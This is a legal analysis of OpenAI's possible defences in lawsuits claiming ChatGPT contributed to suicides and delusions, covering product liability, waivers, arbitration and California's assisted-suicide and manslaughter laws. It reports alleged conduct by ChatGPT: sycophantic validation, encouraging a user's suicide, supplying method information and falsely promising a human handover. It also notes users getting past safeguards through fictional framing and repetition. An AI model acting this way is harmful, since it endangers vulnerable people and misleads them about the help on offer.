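*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI cited several of its rules against Raine. The rules require users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's consent. They also prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm" and bypassing its protective measures.

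Breaking a company's rules does not by itself remove a user's protection under product liability law. To benefit from a breach, OpenAI has to show that it supports a defence the law recognises, such as misuse, shared fault or a valid waiver.

The age rule matters only in Amaurie Lacey's case. His family knew that he used ChatGPT, which a court might treat as consent. If the court did not, OpenAI would still have to explain how the lack of permission led to his death, but a parent who had formally agreed would have seen no more of his chats than his family did.

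OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm could be read as forbidding a suicidal person from raising the subject at all, but OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to respond to people in distress and guide them towards help. A narrower reading, that users may not ask for methods or encouragement, makes more sense. On that reading Lacey broke the rule, and so did Joshua Enneking if his lawyers' account is right. Zane Shamblin's case is less clear, because the published chats show ChatGPT encouraging him but not giving him instructions.

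On the published accounts, none of these rules touches Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden or Joe Ceccanti.

OpenAI's disclaimers give it a better argument against these four. In its answer to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI cited a term under which users accept that they use ChatGPT at their own risk, and a help page that tells them to check its output. OpenAI could fairly say it had warned Brooks not to rely on ChatGPT's opinion of his theory, but Brooks did try to check, and ChatGPT reassured him.

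Kerschner and colleagues, who advise companies on defending such suits, write that failure-to-warn claims often depend on how visible, timely and frequent the warnings were, not just on whether the terms of service contained one. They also suggest that a company may call a risk obvious if its system expressly declined to give professional advice. That could help OpenAI in a case where ChatGPT declined, but ChatGPT readily gave Brooks an opinion on his mental state.

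### Misuse and getting round safeguards

In its court answer, quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI blamed Raine's death partly on "unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". In California, misuse is a complete defense to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and if it was the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI will struggle to meet that standard in a suicide case because it prohibited this use and trained ChatGPT to respond to it.

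Comparative fault is a more realistic aim. Under this rule, the jury divides responsibility by percentage and the judge reduces the damages to match. If a jury valued a case at $10 million and put 30 per cent of the fault on the user, OpenAI would pay $7 million. The California Supreme Court extended the rule to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). Juries compare a teenager's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person of the same age, intelligence and experience, which would favour Lacey's family.

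The claim that a user evaded safeguards also fits Lacey's case best, since he gave ChatGPT an innocent reason for one of his questions. Raine had told ChatGPT that he was "building a character". His parents do not deny this, and they treat it as evidence that the safeguards were weak. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had given Raine the idea by offering to discuss the subject for a piece of writing. If the full chats confirm that, it will be hard for OpenAI to present the excuse as Raine's own clever deception. Nobody has reported that ChatGPT gave Lacey a similar hint.

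Shamblin did not disguise anything. A safeguard that gives way to simple repetition is weak, even if OpenAI could argue that he sent nearly the same goodbye six times to get past the safety message. Enneking sent the kind of message that ChatGPT had told him might lead to a report, which is roughly the opposite of evading a safeguard. The published accounts of Ceccanti, Madden, Irwin and Brooks do not describe anyone trying to trick ChatGPT.

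OpenAI makes a different argument in a Florida suit over a mass shooting at a university, where a plaintiff says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That would be harder to argue about Shamblin and Enneking, who typed out their plans to ChatGPT. OpenAI could still say that a message to its software does not mean its staff knew.

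### Referrals to help and earlier risk factors

ChatGPT's more than 100 referrals are probably OpenAI's best single fact in the Raine case, but they look less impressive beside the number of flagged messages. If OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages and ChatGPT made slightly over 100 referrals, roughly three in four flagged messages brought no referral, even if each referral answered a different flagged message. The two counts may not cover the same messages, though, and a sensible counsellor would not repeat a referral in every reply.

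The content of the other replies matters more than the ratio. A hundred good referrals would not excuse a detailed answer about a suicide method, just as a pharmacist's many careful warnings would not excuse handing over the wrong drug.

OpenAI has published no such count for the seven, and of their published chats, only Shamblin's contain a referral to a crisis line. If OpenAI finds dozens of referrals in Enneking's logs, his case will look quite different. For the people with delusions, OpenAI would need to find replies in which ChatGPT told them to rest, see a doctor or doubt the theory, because a suicide hotline was not the obvious remedy.

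In its answer, OpenAI also relied on Raine's statement to ChatGPT that people had ignored his cries for help, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. Blaming others can reduce what the company owes, because in California a defendant who shares fault generally pays only its own share of the damages for pain, grief and similar losses. But the argument is risky before a jury, and it does not fit most of the seven cases, because the relatives of Shamblin, Madden, Irwin and Ceccanti all tried to intervene.

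The argument about earlier risk factors carries over more easily. OpenAI says that Raine had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company can make the same point about Enneking and, to a lesser extent, Shamblin. This argument is mainly about causation, but it is awkward for OpenAI because the company learned of Raine's history from what he had told ChatGPT. The evidence that he was already vulnerable is therefore also evidence that its product had received that information.

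| Person | Rule apparently broken | Sign of evading a safeguard | Earlier risk in the public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | Self-harm and bypassing; age, if no parent consented | Said he was "building a character" | Suicidal thoughts for years |
| Amaurie Lacey | Self-harm; age, if no parent consented | One innocent explanation, later dropped | Depression, start unclear |
| Zane Shamblin | Possibly self-harm | Repeated a message, disguised nothing | Suicidal thoughts in high school |
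| Joshua Enneking | Self-harm, on his lawyers' account | None quoted | Anxiety and suicidal thoughts |
| Joe Ceccanti | None evident | None quoted | None described |
| Jacob Irwin | None evident | None quoted | Low mood after a breakup |
| Hannah Madden | None evident | None quoted | Not stated |
| Allan Brooks | None evident | None quoted | None, according to his lawyers |

### Missing context in the quoted chats

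OpenAI said the Raines' original complaint included "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them, and said this was to limit the exposure of sensitive material. The family then chose to keep only part of them sealed, as OpenAI acknowledged in an update on 17 December.

OpenAI's objection that the chats are quoted out of context applies to all seven cases, and it is the only defence that doesn't depend on facts about the particular user. It is strongest where the lawyers quote least, as with Madden, Enneking and Ceccanti. OpenAI could also show a jury where the lawyers cut Ceccanti's and Irwin's chats. The objection is weakest for Shamblin's last night, because his parents published the full transcript, and it is in some ways worse than the excerpts.

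Context can also help the plaintiffs. Brooks's transcript became more alarming once Steven Adler had read all of it.

### The liability cap and the arbitration clause

In its Raine answer, OpenAI pointed to the section of its terms that caps its liability at $100 or the user's total payments. If courts fully enforced the cap, the seven cases would be worth almost nothing, but California law makes that unlikely. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for fraud or deliberate injury. The California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that the section also bars clauses that only limit damages for deliberate harm. Since the 1960s, the court has also refused to let sellers use contract terms to avoid strict liability to consumers for defective products.

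That leaves ordinary negligence, for which California courts sometimes enforce waivers, usually in sports and recreation. The cap would therefore matter more if OpenAI persuaded the judge that ChatGPT is a service, because the plaintiffs would then rely mainly on negligence.

The terms also send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case without a jury. The three survivors are suing over their own injuries, so the clause binds them if they validly agreed to it and it is not unconscionable. The lawyers for Brooks and Irwin argue that it is unconscionable.

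The families' position is more complicated because each brings two kinds of claim. A relative who brings a survival action is bound by any valid agreement the dead person made about the claim. A wrongful death claim belongs to the relatives themselves, who did not agree to OpenAI's terms just because the dead person signed up. In *Daniels v. Sunrise Senior Living* (2013), a California appeal court refused to make a daughter arbitrate her wrongful death claim despite an arbitration clause in her mother's agreement with a care home. The state's Supreme Court had required relatives to arbitrate in *Ruiz v. Podolsky* (2010), but it relied on a statute about medical malpractice. So the Shamblins could in theory have to take their son's claim to an arbitrator while their own went to a jury. California judges can sometimes refuse to split a dispute this way if the two decisions might conflict.

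Relatives have less protection against a waiver of liability. Another appeal court held in *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988) that a man could not sign away his relatives' claim, but that his knowing acceptance of the risks of a diving course could still defeat it. OpenAI could try to use its "own risk" term in the same way, but it would have to persuade a judge that somebody who signed up for help with coursework had knowingly accepted the risk that ChatGPT would encourage him to die.

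Lacey's family can also answer both clauses by pointing to his age. California law lets minors cancel most contracts, and if a minor dies, his heirs can cancel them.

Reports on the seven cases mention no request by OpenAI for arbitration. The company has acted as if it expects to stay in court. It backed the coordination petition, and in *Raine* it filed an answer and demanded evidence from the family. It could lose the option to arbitrate as a result, because the California Supreme Court held in *Quach v. California Commerce Club* (2024) that a company can lose its right to arbitrate by litigating, even if the delay did the other side no harm. OpenAI may have decided that arbitration is not worth a public fight with bereaved parents, particularly when it probably could not remove the wrongful death claims from court.

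### Hundreds of millions of users

OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week. With so many users, some will die by suicide whatever ChatGPT does. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die that way each year. At that rate, about 81,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, and some would have talked to ChatGPT shortly before. A few dozen lawsuits therefore cannot show that ChatGPT raises the overall risk. ChatGPT may even lower the risk, because people tell a chatbot things they would be ashamed to tell a friend, and some may follow its advice to call someone.

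OpenAI can also argue that a stricter product would harm some of the people it is meant to protect. If ChatGPT ended every conversation in which someone mentioned suicide, a person who had finally managed to raise the subject would be cut off. The argument is serious, and the plaintiffs don't really answer it by demanding that ChatGPT end such conversations automatically.

OpenAI has not published evidence of how many people in crisis ChatGPT has helped. The benefits it mentioned in February were learning new skills, getting through complicated healthcare systems and supporting scientific research. The plaintiffs could accept all of these without giving up any part of their case, because a chatbot doesn't need to be sycophantic to provide them.

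The plaintiffs' lawyers also use the size of the user base as an argument against OpenAI. In the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's order, they put the number of weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million and wrote that consumers were at risk "at an industrial scale". If ChatGPT responded dangerously to even 1 per cent of the 1.2 million people a week who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people a week.

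In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court exempted prescription drugs from strict liability for their design, partly because it feared that makers would otherwise withhold valuable medicines. OpenAI could ask for similar treatment. However, patients get prescription drugs through a doctor, after regulators have reviewed the trials, while OpenAI released ChatGPT directly to the public. Even with the exemption, drug makers must warn of their products' dangers.

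### Blaming the model, and AB 316

OpenAI might also say that nobody at the company wrote the replies Shamblin read or could have predicted them. The National Law Review suggests that this could complicate claims about defective design, because no particular line of code produces a particular reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of rival company Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words over others.

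A California law, AB 316, restricts this defence. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law still allows other defences, so OpenAI can dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame somebody else. The boundary is hard to draw, because a good lawyer can turn much of the forbidden argument that the model acted by itself into an argument that OpenAI could not have foreseen what the model would do, which the law appears to allow.

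AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, eight weeks after the plaintiffs filed the seven suits and months after the events at issue. California courts presume that a new law does not change the legal consequences of past conduct, though they often apply new rules about how to run a trial. The plaintiffs could argue that AB 316 merely confirms the old principle that a maker is responsible for what its product does.

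The dispute may never arise. Reports of OpenAI's answer in the Raine case mention no claim that ChatGPT acted on its own, and such a claim would conflict with the rest of the company's defence. OpenAI credits its training and safeguards for the 100 referrals, so it could not easily blame the harmful replies on a machine beyond its control.

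## Whether the assisted suicide and manslaughter laws apply

The day after the lawyers filed the seven suits, Fortune reported that they alleged "wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence". These are private suits, and nobody is being prosecuted. Only a public prosecutor can bring criminal charges in California. The families cite the assisted suicide and manslaughter laws only to support negligence per se, which would let a civil jury presume that OpenAI was careless if it broke either law.

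Only the families of the four who died cite the law on aiding suicide, and only the Shamblins also cite the manslaughter law, according to the petition published with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Raines cited neither. Fortune's wording also wrongly suggests that all seven suits rely on these laws.

### The two laws and the presumption

Section 401(a) of the California Penal Code applies to anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages another to commit suicide". The current version of Section 401 exempts people who follow the state's End of Life Option Act, which lets doctors prescribe life-ending drugs to some terminally ill patients.

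Section 192 defines manslaughter as an unlawful killing without malice. Under subdivision (b), it is involuntary if the killer was committing a minor crime, or was doing something lawful but dangerous "without due caution and circumspection". The Shamblins presumably allege the second kind, because releasing a chatbot is lawful. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes them as the first plaintiffs to allege that OpenAI and Altman committed manslaughter by deploying ChatGPT.

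The Penal Code's definition of a person includes corporations, so a company can break either law. ChatGPT is not a person, so the family has to show that OpenAI or Altman broke one of them.

The presumption comes from section 669 of California's Evidence Code, which sets four conditions. A jury usually decides the first two and a judge the last two. The family doesn't need a criminal conviction and has to prove only that the violation more likely than not occurred. The table applies the four conditions to Zane Shamblin's case.

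| Condition | Aiding suicide, section 401(a) | Involuntary manslaughter, section 192(b) |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant broke a law | Disputed: did OpenAI intend his death and take part in it? | Disputed: was this a killing, and was OpenAI reckless enough? |
| The violation caused the death | Disputed | Disputed |
| The law was meant to prevent this kind of event | Very likely met | Met if his death counts as a killing |
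| The law was meant to protect people like him | Very likely met | Probably met, since it protects everyone |

The last two conditions, which concern the kind of death and the kind of victim, should give the Shamblins little trouble under the suicide law. Justice Mosk (1983), in *In re Joseph G*, explained that states pass such laws partly to deter people from encouraging a suicide for their own ends. OpenAI could object that the legislators who wrote the law in 1873 were not thinking of software, but that does not bear on either condition. OpenAI can separately dispute causation by arguing that Shamblin's own act broke the chain of causation. The first condition is the hardest to satisfy.

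### Whether words are enough

California courts have read section 401 more narrowly than its wording suggests. In *Joseph G.*, two 16-year-old boys made a suicide pact and drove off a cliff, and the driver survived. A juvenile court found him guilty of murder, but the California Supreme Court reversed, holding that he had only aided a suicide. Earlier cases had usually treated carrying out the fatal act as murder and merely supplying the means as aiding a suicide. Justice Mosk declined to apply that distinction mechanically to the driver because both boys had faced the same risk at the same moment.

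The elements of the lesser crime, assisted suicide, appear most clearly in *People v. Ryan N.* (2001) (also *In re Ryan N.*). A teenager had helped a suicidal acquaintance obtain pills, handed them to her and urged her on. Presiding Justice McGuiness wrote that a prosecutor must prove that the defendant specifically intended the victim's suicide and took some active and direct part in bringing it about, and that the victim died by suicide. The young woman survived, so the court held that the teenager had only attempted the crime.

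The judges use "active" in two ways. In *Joseph G.*, taking an active part in the fatal act itself makes the crime murder. In *Ryan N.*, the active part that section 401 requires can be in the events leading up to that act.

OpenAI's best argument is that ChatGPT supplied only words. Shamblin already had the means with him, and no court in the leading California cases found a violation based on words alone. The teenager in *Ryan N.* had handed over the pills. In *Donaldson v. Lungren* (1992), Justice Gilbert considered the case of a man with an incurable brain disease who wanted help to die so that his body could be frozen. Under that decision, as McGuiness later quoted it, the crime requires "affirmative and direct conduct", such as providing a weapon.

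The Shamblins can answer with the rest of McGuiness's opinion. He held that a defendant need not have supplied the means, and he ruled out liability for merely urging someone towards a "hypothetical" suicide. Shamblin's suicide was not hypothetical on his last night. He had told ChatGPT about his note and his preparations, and according to McGuireWoods, his parents allege that it praised those preparations and repeatedly asked if he was ready. If a human friend had sent those messages, a court could well call that direct participation, especially since the legislature chose the word "encourages".

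Amaurie Lacey's and Joshua Enneking's families have a stronger argument on participation because they allege that ChatGPT gave practical information about a method. The law covers advice as well as aid, and such information is a form of advice, even though it is not a weapon or a drug. Joe Ceccanti's wife has the weakest argument because her lawyers quote no reply from ChatGPT that a court could treat as aid, advice or encouragement.

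### Whether a company acted "deliberately"

A family that wins the argument about participation must also show intent, and the closest precedent on intent, a civil case, favours OpenAI. John McCollum, who was 19 and had serious emotional problems, died by suicide in 1984 while listening to records by the rock singer Ozzy Osbourne. His family sued Osbourne and the record company, CBS, partly under section 401. They argued that the defendants knew some of Osbourne's fans were troubled young people who were unusually open to his influence.

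The trial judge upheld the defendants' demurrer and an appeal court agreed. Justice Croskey wrote in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc* (1988) that the family had to show that the defendants specifically intended John's suicide and directly took part in it. Deliberately releasing the music was not enough, even if they knew that fragile listeners might react badly. He required families using section 401 in a civil suit to prove the elements of the crime, but he did not rule out such suits.

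Most of the Shamblins' allegations about deliberate conduct concern ChatGPT's design. According to McGuireWoods' summary, they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to act as an unlicensed therapist, keep talking to suicidal users, validate their thinking and display a false message about handing over to a human. OpenAI may have chosen some of these features deliberately, but that would not mean it intended a particular user, or any user, to die.

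The plaintiffs' own account of OpenAI's motive further weakens their theory and is probably OpenAI's best answer to it. They say the company wanted people to keep using ChatGPT, and a user's death would work against that goal. A jury could believe that OpenAI was greedy and careless about the consequences without believing that it wanted Shamblin dead.

The plaintiffs can reply that a chatbot differs from a record. Croskey stressed that Osbourne had made his recordings years before and that there was "no dynamic interaction" with particular listeners, whereas ChatGPT answered Shamblin message by message for over four hours. Croskey mentioned this difference while explaining why the defendants owed no duty of care, so it should help the Shamblins with ordinary negligence, and perhaps with participation, but it doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI intended.

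The family could also try to prove intent from ChatGPT's replies. Laura Marquez-Garrett, one of their lawyers, said that if ChatGPT had been human, "there would be a manslaughter investigation at the very least", according to IBTimes UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide*. A prosecutor could infer a human writer's intent from such messages, but a company's intent normally comes from the people who act for it, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wrote or read these. AB 316, if it applies at all, would stop OpenAI from arguing that ChatGPT caused the harm autonomously, but it would not establish that the company shared the intent ChatGPT's messages appear to show.

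### Combining what different parts of the company knew

Perhaps no single employee had to know everything. One team at OpenAI might have known that ChatGPT encouraged attachment, another might have known that its safeguards weakened in long chats, and the company's software might have detected that Shamblin was in danger. The plaintiffs could ask the court to combine this information.

Federal courts have disagreed about whether to combine employees' knowledge when deciding what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a conviction after the trial judge told jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), another appeals court refused to let a jury combine several employees' innocent knowledge to find that a company had knowingly made false claims.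 Neither decision binds a California judge.

Automatic flags are harder to count as OpenAI's knowledge, because software is not an employee. The Raine case has the best public evidence about them. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's moderation systems flagged his chats for self-harm but did not intervene, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by* (2025) reports a more useful allegation, that OpenAI used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, people at the company made a decision, and their knowledge counts as OpenAI's.

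There is no public count of flagged messages for Shamblin, but the safety messages near the end suggest that some part of the system had detected the danger. OpenAI would say that those messages show an attempt to prevent his death rather than encourage it. His parents would say that the promise of human help was false and did nothing to prevent his death.

But even if the court accepts all this evidence, it proves only knowledge, and section 401 requires intent. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeal court considered when a jury can infer intent from knowledge. The owner of a telephone answering service knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court held that this was not enough to show that he intended to further their business, though it might have been enough if he had a stake in that business, for example by charging them inflated prices. The court also suggested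 that knowledge alone might be enough for some serious crimes. The Shamblins could rely on that suggestion, but they would need to show that OpenAI knew about their son's situation in particular. If they showed only that OpenAI knew some users were suicidal, their case would be similar to the McCollum family's.

### Manslaughter

One advantage of the manslaughter law for the Shamblins is that it doesn't require anyone to have intended a death. It requires criminal negligence, which is conduct reckless enough to show a disregard for human life. California courts judge this by what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have realised, so the family would not have to establish what OpenAI as a whole was thinking.

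A California appeal court held in *Granite Construction v. Superior Court* (1983) that prosecutors could charge a corporation with manslaughter. In 2020 the power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire. PG&E's failures built up over many years, much as the plaintiffs say OpenAI's did over the year after it released GPT-4o. The comparison fails on one important point, because Shamblin carried out the fatal act himself, while the fire killed people who were trying to live.

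OpenAI's best defence is that California has a separate law, section 401, for people who contribute to somebody else's suicide. Mosk described such laws as a way of removing these cases from "the harsh consequences of homicide law". If careless encouragement were manslaughter, it would carry up to four years in custody, while deliberate encouragement under section 401 carries up to three. The legislature is unlikely to have intended a longer maximum sentence for carelessness.

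The Shamblins' lawyers can cite *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts case that shows words sent from a distance can amount to manslaughter. Michelle Carter, who was 17, encouraged her boyfriend's suicide in texts and phone calls, and told him to continue when he stopped partway through his attempt. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. But Massachusetts had no law against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors had no lesser crime to charge. Carter also knew exactly what her boyfriend was doing, and the Shamblins would have to show that OpenAI's design and testing decisions were comparably reckless.

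### What the presumption would add

Negligence per se is most useful when a law sets a precise rule. If a driver runs a red light and injures someone, the jury can presume carelessness from the violation unless the driver offers a good excuse. The injured person does not have to persuade the jury that a careful driver would have stopped.

Neither of the two laws in these cases makes it easier for the families to prove that OpenAI was careless. To show that OpenAI broke section 401, they must prove that it intended a suicide. To show that it broke section 192(b), they must prove criminal negligence. Both are much worse than ordinary carelessness, so a family that can prove either one doesn't need a presumption that OpenAI was careless, and a family that can prove only ordinary carelessness can't use the presumption.

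California courts also treat negligence per se as a rule of evidence within a negligence claim, not as a separate claim. In *Shamblin*, Tech Justice Law lists aiding suicide as a separate claim, which gives OpenAI an easy technical objection. The lawyers could answer it by moving the same allegations into their negligence claims.

Citing a broken law could also help the families challenge OpenAI's $100 liability cap. Section 1668 of the Civil Code limits waivers of liability for violations of law, including negligent ones. In *Capri v. L.A. Fitness* (2006), an appeal court refused to enforce a gym's waiver against a member who alleged that the gym had broken health and safety rules. But California courts already refuse to enforce most waivers of gross negligence and deliberate injury, so a family that proved assisted suicide or manslaughter would probably defeat the cap anyway.

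The criminal laws may help the families more in other parts of the case than in the formal claim. Proof of intent or extreme recklessness would support punitive damages, and an accusation of manslaughter puts pressure on a company that would rather settle quietly. The allegations also give the lawyers a reason to demand documents about what OpenAI's managers knew and wanted. If Judge Schulman dismissed this part of the suits, the families would lose fairly little because they would keep their product liability and ordinary negligence claims.

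### Rulings and a later complaint

Press and legal reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling on whether either law covers a chatbot's maker. When Judge Murphy coordinated the cases, he chose the First Appellate District to hear appeals. That court decided *Ryan N.*, so OpenAI can expect the judges there to start by reading section 401 as requiring specific intent.

Michael Lines's later suit may avoid the problem of intent. If the business code claim in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) relies on the psychology licensing rule, the presumption would help Lines more than it would help the Shamblins, because a company can break a licensing rule without intending harm. He would still have to persuade the court that a chatbot can practise psychology.

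## Whether ChatGPT is a product and whether its words are protected

OpenAI's broader arguments could hurt all seven plaintiffs' cases far more than its objections to the criminal-law theories. It can argue that ChatGPT is a service outside product liability law, that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies, and that Section 230 shields the company from liability for them. A judge can consider all three arguments on a demurrer, before either side has proved anything.

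Schulman has few precedents that he must follow. He is bound by the published decisions of the California Supreme Court and the state's appeal courts, and by the US Supreme Court on federal questions such as free speech. Nearly every ruling on chatbots and social media so far comes from other trial judges or the lower federal courts, whose reasoning he can adopt or reject.

### Product or service

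American judges often start from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by judges and scholars, which defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Something intangible, such as electricity, can also qualify if people buy and use it much as they do tangible property, but services cannot. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court relied on this definition in her October 2023 ruling on social media, and noted that the judge, not the jury, decides what counts as a product.

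OpenAI cannot settle whether ChatGPT is a product by calling it a "software-based service" in its filings. The plaintiffs in Judge Kuhl's case pointed out that the social media companies called their platforms "products" outside court, and she gave that no weight. By the same reasoning, the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* doesn't help the plaintiffs suing OpenAI.

There is also no firm rule on whether software is a product or a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* states that courts have typically treated it as a service, but the 1984 California decision it cites was about tax on programs that a company delivered on punch cards. A tax case raises different issues from a case about who should pay for a death.

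OpenAI's oldest useful precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became seriously ill after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using a published guide. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the physical book might be a product but the information in it was not. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT's replies are information too. But the court treated aircraft navigation charts differently, and suggested that software might resemble a chart if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". Kuhl pointed out that this was only a passing remark, because the case involved no software.

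In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen* (1985), a publisher's chart left out the highest land near an airport, and a California appeal court held that strict liability could apply. Unlike *Winter*, the decision binds Schulman. A chart is nothing but information, so the plaintiffs can cite the case to show that information is sometimes a product. Kuhl distinguished it because every pilot got the same faulty chart, whereas social media adapts to each user. ChatGPT falls somewhere in between, because OpenAI supplied millions of people with the same trained model, which had the same tendency to flatter, but each of them read different replies.

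Kuhl's ruling is the fullest discussion by a California judge, and it favours OpenAI. She wrote that applying product liability to social media would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She thought the usual tests for a defective design wouldn't work because they depend on a product having a settled purpose. A lawn mower has one, but people use Facebook for purposes as different as seeing pictures of their grandchildren and finding customers. The plaintiffs also accused the companies of deliberately exploiting children, and she wanted a jury to judge that conduct directly.

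Much of this applies to ChatGPT, which has even more uses than Facebook and, with persistent memory, adapts to each user. The plaintiffs' best answer is based on the reasons for strict liability. Courts developed it partly because injured people struggled to prove that a manufacturer had been careless, and because a design could contain dangers that the manufacturer had never analysed. Both difficulties arise with a language model, since even its developers cannot say precisely why it produced certain words. But the plaintiffs weaken this answer by alleging that OpenAI knew about the dangers all along. Kuhl made the same point about the social media companies, describing their alleged defects as features rather than bugs.

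Another California trial judge had reached a similar result seven months earlier. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), the sister of a murdered federal security officer sued Meta, alleging that Facebook had helped bring his killers together. The judge dismissed her negligent design claim because Facebook, as a platform that connects its users, was "more akin to a service than a product", according to the National Law Review. That reasoning applies poorly to ChatGPT, which does not connect its users with each other.

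### Which claims would survive

If OpenAI won on this question, the plaintiffs would lose strict liability, including the risk-benefit test that makes OpenAI justify its design, but OpenAI would still owe its users reasonable care. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore goes too far when it predicts that such a ruling would be "dispositive", or decide the litigation.

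The plaintiffs might have to rewrite their complaints. In 2023 Kuhl dismissed four product claims, two of them for negligence, because the plaintiffs in that case had based all four on product liability principles. A separate claim for ordinary negligence survived. The November plaintiffs bring the same four claims but no claim for ordinary negligence. If Schulman ruled as Kuhl did, Allan Brooks would be left with only an unfair competition claim, under which he cannot recover ordinary damages, and the families' wrongful death claims would depend on the weak criminal-law theories. Schulman would probably let all the plaintiffs amend their complaints, as California judges usually do when a plaintiff can fix the problem.

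Kuhl also rejected the social media plaintiffs' claim for negligent undertaking, a theory that Michael Lines added in his 2026 suit against OpenAI. The plaintiffs had complained about poor age checks, but she found that they were no worse off than with no checks. Zane Shamblin's parents could answer that a person waiting for promised human help may be worse off than one who knows that no help is coming.

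A recent verdict suggests that a plaintiff can win without strict liability. In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a 20-year-old Californian blamed her addiction, depression and suicidal thoughts on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. A Los Angeles jury found in her favor on 25 March 2026. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says the jury applied "product liability logic" to algorithms. But Kuhl had dismissed the product claims in that proceeding more than two years earlier, so the plaintiff presumably won on negligence. If so, the verdict should worry OpenAI even if Schulman agrees that ChatGPT is a service.

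Being treated as a service provider could also create problems for OpenAI. In March 2026 Nippon Life, an insurer, sued the company in a federal court in Illinois over a person's use of ChatGPT to conduct a legal case without a lawyer. Nippon Life alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT practised law without a licence. Epstein Becker Green presents the suit as an example of the service approach, in which courts often judge care by professional standards. The November plaintiffs similarly allege that ChatGPT practised psychology without a licence. If OpenAI insists that ChatGPT provides a personal service, a judge might be more inclined to ask what a competent professional would have done for Shamblin.

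### Judging each feature separately

In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who manages the federal social media cases in Oakland, examined each function that the plaintiffs challenged rather than decide whether a whole platform was a product. She asked whether each function resembled tangible property or was closer to ideas and expression. Parental controls and age checks, for example, could count as products.

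This approach would probably give the ChatGPT plaintiffs part of what they want. A lawyer can describe persistent memory, age checks or the lack of an automatic end to a conversation without quoting any replies. Sycophancy is harder to separate from expression because it appears only in the words. That is a problem for the plaintiffs, because OpenAI would find sycophancy the hardest trait to defend on its merits. Their best option would be to describe it as a training decision, such as the one OpenAI made in April 2025 to reward replies that users liked, before the model wrote any of the resulting replies.

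### What *Garcia* decided and how it ended

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the plaintiffs' best-known precedent because it involved a chatbot. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died at 14 after long conversations with characters on Character.AI. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company's argument that product liability law did not apply to "a service like C.AI or to intangible content and ideas". The company also objected that software was not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

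On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court for central Florida, refused to dismiss the product claims. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in it. In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This reasoning is generous to plaintiffs, because everything a chatbot writes is possible only because of its design, which leaves little for the exception for ideas to cover.

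Conway also allowed claims against Google to continue. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, she accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build its models into the app. Plaintiffs who have sued Microsoft along with OpenAI could try the same theory, though they would need to allege more than Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

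No higher court reviewed the decision. Character.AI's side asked for permission to appeal immediately, and the free speech group FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) backed the request, but Conway denied it in July 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

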